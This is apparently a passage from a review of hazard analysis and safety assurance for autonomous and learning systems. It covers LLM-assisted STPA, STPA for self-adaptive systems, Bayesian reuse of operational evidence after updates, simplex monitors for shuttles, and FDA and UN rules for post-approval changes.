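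*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a more controlled tool and describes how language models typically go wrong in hazard analysis. A model may cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a requirement that nobody can test, such as "the system should be safe". The team may also not record which prompt produced which result.

In one hazard analysis tool, a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary program code then creates four empty entries for each command, one for each of STPA's types of unsafe control action, so 20 commands produce 80 entries. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Other code checks the result for faults such as vague wording and unverified standards, and blocks the PDF report until somebody corrects the errors or gives a reason for overriding them.

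The model also receives 21 written rules, such as to state its confidence and not to invent facts. On 20 test cases meant to provoke mistakes, the rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not improve it. The quality of the analysis also depended on the model. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models independently arrived at 18 of the 21 rules, and a weaker pair at 12. An early test seemed to show a jump to full coverage, but the jump disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test with fixed settings.

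The empty entries guarantee that the model covers every command in the control structure. But the model also creates that structure, so a command it leaves out has no entries. If the control structure for the shuttle omits the remote operator's command to restart after a stop, the analysis can look complete without covering that command.

Comparing the answers of several models could reveal some omissions, but it is hard to tell when two models have found the same hazard. When the tool compared labels, it reported total disagreement because the models used different names for the same controller. Comparing words worked better, and comparing meanings raised the match rate by a further 43 to 61 percentage points. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models learn from much of the same text and can miss the same hazards, as two teams of analysts do when they use the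 same checklist.

The evaluation does not establish whether the tool finds more hazards than experienced analysts do. For now, a sensible use is to have people list hazards themselves before the model adds to the list. If they read the model's list first, they may stop looking for hazards that are not on it.

### What the new guidance asks for

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles that supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Manufacturers who follow it have to derive safety requirements for a learned component from the hazards of the whole vehicle. They also have to manage the training and test data as carefully as other parts of the design, analyse why the component's outputs might be inadequate, and support their safety argument with evidence. For the pedestrian detector, the hazard of hitting a wheelchair user would lead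 to a requirement for the detector, then a requirement for images of wheelchair users, and finally a test on separate images.

The National Academies recommend a similar chain and describe it in more detail. Engineers first divide the operational domain into scenarios, such as turning across a pedestrian crossing in the rain. For each scenario, they specify how much training data the component needs and how the data should vary. To estimate the amount, they can measure how the error rate falls as they add data. Suppose the detector misses 8% of pedestrians with 10,000 training images, 4% with 100,000 and 2% with a million. If the pattern continues, reducing the misses to 1% would take about 10 million images. Engineers can then decide whether to collect them or spend the money on a second type of sensor.

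A separate team should write its own data requirements and collect its own test images, so that the tests may include groups of people the developers forgot. The tests should also check whether the component relies on shortcuts, for example by changing the background of an image. The component has to report its uncertainty, and the vehicle should act on it, for example by slowing down as it approaches an object the software cannot identify.

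The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and that engineers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational domain. Their findings suggest that engineers cannot fully reach this goal before release, because tests cannot cover situations that nobody has listed. The National Academies therefore also call for a process that detects new situations during use, collects data on them and retrains the component.

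## Keeping the analysis valid when the system changes

A hazard analysis covers a system as it was at the time, but autonomous systems often change afterwards. A company may send new software to its shuttles overnight, or a shuttle may adjust its own settings as it drives. Engineers then have to work out which parts of the analysis still hold.

### Three kinds of change

Most changes are updates, in which developers write or train a new version and the machines install it. Some systems also switch by themselves among configurations that engineers prepared in advance. Others keep learning in use, so their behaviour comes to depend on what they have experienced since release. Each kind of change can break different assumptions:

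| Kind of change | Example | Assumptions it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's update | New software for predicting cyclists' paths | Test results describe the software now in use; the other parts still suit its outputs |
| Switch between prepared configurations | Gentler braking settings on a wet road | The system knows which conditions it is in; the switch itself is safe |
| Learning in use | A shuttle learns how large a gap it needs at a roundabout | The analyst knows what the system can do; somebody has tested the behaviour it now has |

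An update can also cause problems in parts of the system that nobody changed. The National Academies note that when engineers retrain a car to recognise a new type of vehicle, they also have to change how the car plans its path around that type. For example, if an update made the shuttle's detector report electric scooters as a separate class, planning software with no rule for scooters might treat them as stationary.

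A system that keeps learning while in use is the hardest case because it has no finished version to analyse. If 500 shuttles each learn from their own trips, they become 500 slightly different systems, each with little test evidence of its own.

### Treating the adapting part as a controller

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to systems that change their own behaviour or structure. It divides such a system into a managed system, which does the job, and a managing system, which adjusts it. Most earlier methods covered hazards in the managed system and assumed that the managing system made its changes correctly. Diemert and Weber treat the managing system as a controller too, so its command to change a setting can be an unsafe control action.

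They also add a step in which the analyst classifies each adaptation by its effect on safety:

| Type | Adaptation | What the analyst must consider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not affect safety functions | It interferes with them anyway, for instance by using too much processor time |
| I | Picks from options that are safe in all conditions | The system applies an option that is not on the list |
| II | Picks from options that are safe only in certain conditions | The system has wrong or outdated information about the conditions |
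| III | Works out new options in use, or uses options that nobody could show to be safe beforehand | As for type II, and the system may also have conflicting goals or start its fail-safe response too late |

The shuttle's wet-road braking is type II. Learning how large a gap to accept is type III.

One of the three examples is a water heater whose managing system chooses how strongly the heater reacts to temperature errors. It picks from prepared settings, but the safety of each setting depends on current conditions, such as how fast water flows in, so the adaptation is type II. The only hazard is excessive temperature.

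For example, a 20-kilowatt heater raises the temperature of 10 litres of water a minute by about 29°C, so water that enters at 15°C leaves at 44°C. If the flow halves and the power stays the same, the water reaches 72°C, which is hot enough to scald. A setting that reduces the power too slowly could therefore be safe at high flow but dangerous at low flow.

The managing system has four parts that share a store of knowledge about the heater and its surroundings. Each can contribute to overheating:

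| Part | Its job | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Records the current flow | Records a drop in flow too late |
| Analyser | Works out which settings are safe now | Accepts a high-flow setting because the recorded flow is out of date |
| Planner | Chooses a setting and plans the change | Chooses a setting that the analyser ruled out |
| Executor | Applies the setting | Applies it but does not record the change, so the next choice starts from wrong information |

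Diemert and Weber list the late flow reading among the eight unsafe control actions they found. They also describe 12 scenarios that could lead to overheating and propose 15 mitigations. An engineer could, for example, require the heater to use its most cautious setting whenever the flow reading is more than a second old. An ordinary STPA could find the same problem, but only if the analyst thought to include the managing system in the control diagram.

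The other two examples, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle, are type III, and their analyses identified 29 and 45 unsafe control actions, respectively. The three examples show that analysts can apply the method, but Diemert and Weber did all the analyses themselves. They did not test whether other analysts would get similar results, or whether the extension finds more hazards than ordinary STPA. The method assumes a managing system with these four parts, and it works only at design time. If a system generates new options while running, an analyst can identify which checks it needs, but the system must run them itself.

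### How an update weakens earlier evidence

Suppose a company's 500 shuttles each drive ten hours a day and have together driven 3 million hours without a serious collision. By the rule for rare failures, this shows with 95% confidence that the rate of serious collisions is below one per million hours. The company then installs new software for predicting cyclists' paths, and the shuttles drive for a week, or 35,000 hours, without a serious collision.

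The old record should count for something, but not in full. The brakes, the sensors and most of the software are the same as before, but the new part can make mistakes that the old one never made, so the company can't reasonably keep claiming a rate below one in a million hours. If it discarded the old record, the week of driving would show only that the rate is below about one in 12,000 hours. Rebuilding the record would take 600 days. A company that updated its software every two months would never manage it, because each version would drive only 300,000 hours.

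*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes how to carry over part of the evidence using conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers first state two probabilities that they can defend without using the driving record: the probability θ that the old version met a strict safety goal, and the probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Many sets of assumptions about the two versions fit these probabilities, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the new version's safety.

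In a simplified form, where "safe" means practically no serious collisions and "dangerous" means a rate just above the limit *p*, this worst case has three possibilities:

- both versions are safe, with probability G = θ + φ − 1;
- both versions are dangerous, with probability 1 − θ;
- the old version was safe and the new one is dangerous, with probability 1 − φ.

After *a* hours with the old version and *b* hours with the new one, all without a serious collision, the confidence that the new version is safe is

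G / (G + (1 − θ) e^(−p(a + b)) + (1 − φ) e^(−pb))

The old record, *a*, appears only in the term for the case where both versions are dangerous. A long record makes that case unlikely, but only driving with the new version can reduce the chance that the update introduced a danger.

For the shuttles, *p* is one in a million hours and *a* is 3 million. If θ is 90%, the new version needs the following record to reach 95% confidence:

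| Belief that the new version is no worse (φ) | Collision-free hours needed | Days for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 0 |
| 95% | 210,000 | 41 |
| 90% | 910,000 | 183 |
| 80% | 1,720,000 | 343 |

In Zhao and colleagues' example, engineers with a strong prior belief in the safety of a first version need 69 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If they are certain that the next version is no worse, it needs no further miles. With a 1% doubt, it needs 19 million miles, and with a 20% doubt, it needs more than 170 million, which is more than the first version needed. The next version can need more miles because the engineers believe that the first version met the strict goal, but believe only that the next one is probably no worse than the first.

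The method assumes a constant failure rate for each version, and its result depends heavily on φ, which nobody can measure directly. In the shuttle example, changing φ from 95% to 90% makes a difference of almost five months of driving. The company could at least check φ against its own history. If 5 of its last 100 updates made the shuttles worse, it could hardly justify a φ of 99%.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is more sceptical. It says that data from earlier versions of learned software probably cannot be used to support a reliability claim, because engineers cannot explain how the models work. This objection is strong for a retrained network, since any of its answers may have changed, but weaker when much of the protection comes from a simple safety system that the update does not change.

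Evidence also loses value when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply a similar method to a car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. In winter 14% of scenarios are difficult, compared with 9% in summer. They calculate that 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones.

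Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give a worst-case confidence of 84.4% for 200 summer scenarios and no winter evidence, but their stated assumptions allow a value as low as 82.7%, so the calculation needs checking. They plan to cover software updates in later work.

### Limits, shadow mode and gradual release

The simplest response is to limit what may change. Engineers could let a learning shuttle adjust the gap it accepts at roundabouts, but only between five and eight seconds, and analyse that whole range before release. The analysis becomes difficult when several settings can change together. Ten settings with five values each give almost 10 million combinations, so the engineers also have to limit how many settings can vary.

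Developers can first run an updated version in shadow mode, without control of the vehicle. This works well for testing detection, because engineers can check whether a pedestrian was there, but less well for testing decisions. If the new version would have entered a roundabout while the old one waited, engineers cannot tell from the recording whether an approaching driver would have braked.

The new version eventually has to take control, and developers can limit the harm by starting with a few vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers deploy a vehicle in stages and use safe operation at each stage to build confidence in the next.

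Suppose an update causes a serious collision every 20,000 driving hours on average. The company should expect one every four days if it updates all 500 shuttles, and one every 80 days if it updates only 25. A small release does not prevent the first collision, which takes the same number of driving hours on average either way, but it reduces how much the shuttles drive before the company can withdraw the software. If withdrawal takes two days, the full fleet drives another 10,000 hours in that time, with about a 39% chance of at least one more collision, while the 25 shuttles drive 500 hours.

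### A simple monitor around a learned controller

Engineers can also surround the learned component with simpler components they can verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) describes a design with three parts: a high-performance controller that doesn't have to be trusted, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that selects which one controls the system. Engineers originally developed this design to test new controllers and update control systems safely.

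*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit what the learned controller may do without verifying the controller. Developers can therefore replace the controller and keep the evidence for the monitor, as long as the monitor's assumptions still hold.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose the shuttle's monitor can reliably detect an obstacle of a certain height from 20 metres, the backup takes half a second to respond, and it brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The shuttle can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies

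0.5v + v²/8 ≤ 20

which gives a top speed of 10.8 metres per second, or about 39 km/h. If an update made the shuttle drive at 50 km/h, the monitor would no longer guarantee that it could stop.

If engineers fix such limits in advance, they have to make them cautious enough for all conditions, but recalculating them as the machine moves takes more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a method that does most of the calculation in advance and adapts the result to current conditions. In three test runs, the system stayed within its sideways limit of one metre, and the backup took over about once per run, for 1.05 seconds at most.

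Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured what a cautious monitor costs. They used a driving simulator and made a learned driving system behave as if it had missed a stationary obstacle. One monitor used a laser scanner and braked to a stop for any obstacle that seemed too close. Another also used lane positions from the learned system, so it could merely ease off the accelerator for an obstacle in the next lane. Each version drove ten times past each obstacle:

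| Version | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, harmless obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Monitor with lane positions | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both monitors prevented every collision, but the simpler one also stopped the car for a harmless obstacle in nine runs out of ten. The monitored cars that did finish took longer, about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. In a separate simulation, the monitor sent the obstacle's location to the planning software, and the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping.

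The lane positions make the monitor less cautious but also give it a new way to fail. Suppose a lane error has a 20% chance of causing an accident by itself, a missed obstacle has a 50% chance, and a lane error misleads the monitor 40% of the time. If the learned system makes both errors at once, the chance of an accident is 60% without a monitor, 20% with the simple monitor and 36% with the one that uses lane positions.

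Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a car needs correct lane positions anyway and because lane detection does not depend on obstacle detection. But in their test system, a single network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same sensor data, so fog or an update could make both worse at once. Their guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still, so it does not cover the cyclist at the roundabout.

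A learned monitor can be less reliable than engineers would expect from its settings. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors that predict when a robot is about to fail at a task. The researchers set one to raise false alarms 5% of the time, but its actual rate was 26.5%. Another had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, yet acting on its alarms was estimated to do more harm than good. In runs where the robots continued despite the alarms and the researchers could compare the times, more than half of each monitor's alarms came too late to help. Engineers therefore need to measure how often a monitor's alarms lead to a better outcome, as well as how often they are correct.

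### Updating the safety case from field data

A safety case can also change as evidence comes in from use. If it makes a separate claim for each situation, much as Herd and colleagues keep separate estimates, new data affect only the relevant claims. Suppose the shuttle's safety case claims that the software detects at least 95% of pedestrians in time on rainy nights, but in use it detects only 180 out of 200. The company would have to withdraw that claim and keep the shuttles off the road on rainy nights until it had improved the software, but it could keep the claim for dry days.

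Engineers cannot tell from a shuttle's detections alone which pedestrians it missed, so they need a second sensor or people to check the recordings. Even then, a pedestrian missed by both the software and the check is not counted. The company also has to record the software version for each observation, or data from an old version will hide a fault in the new one. Herd and colleagues have so far tested their method only on single components, so engineers still have to use other methods to work out how a drop in detection affects the risk of a collision.

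### How regulators treat changes after approval

In the United States, medical device manufacturers can have future changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on these plans for software that uses AI. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with an approved plan does not need a new application for each change the plan covers, but some other changes still require one. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them with acceptance criteria set in advance, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

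*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. They retrained it and tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training. It had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly rules out). It also could not perform worse than the previous version by more than a set margin in any subgroup of patients.

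The fixed targets matter because small losses can add up. If each version only had to come within three percentage points of the last, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 78% in four updates. A fixed minimum of 85% would block the second update, because it would lower sensitivity to 84%.

These plans are still uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 had one. The Fibresolve plan also covers a device that stays fixed between updates. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* warns that a device that keeps learning could drift from the version the regulator reviewed. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

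The rules for road vehicles vary by country. UN Regulation 156, which the European Union and Japan apply, requires carmakers to check whether a software update affects anything the authorities have approved. If it does, the carmaker may need to have the approval extended. The United States does not require federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety agency NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a safety defect.

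Waymo's recall over school buses shows the weakness of correcting problems after release, since NHTSA was still examining the fix a year after Waymo installed it. Reviewing the original update before release might have prevented the problem, but only if the tests had included a case where the car calculated that it was blocking a stopped school bus.
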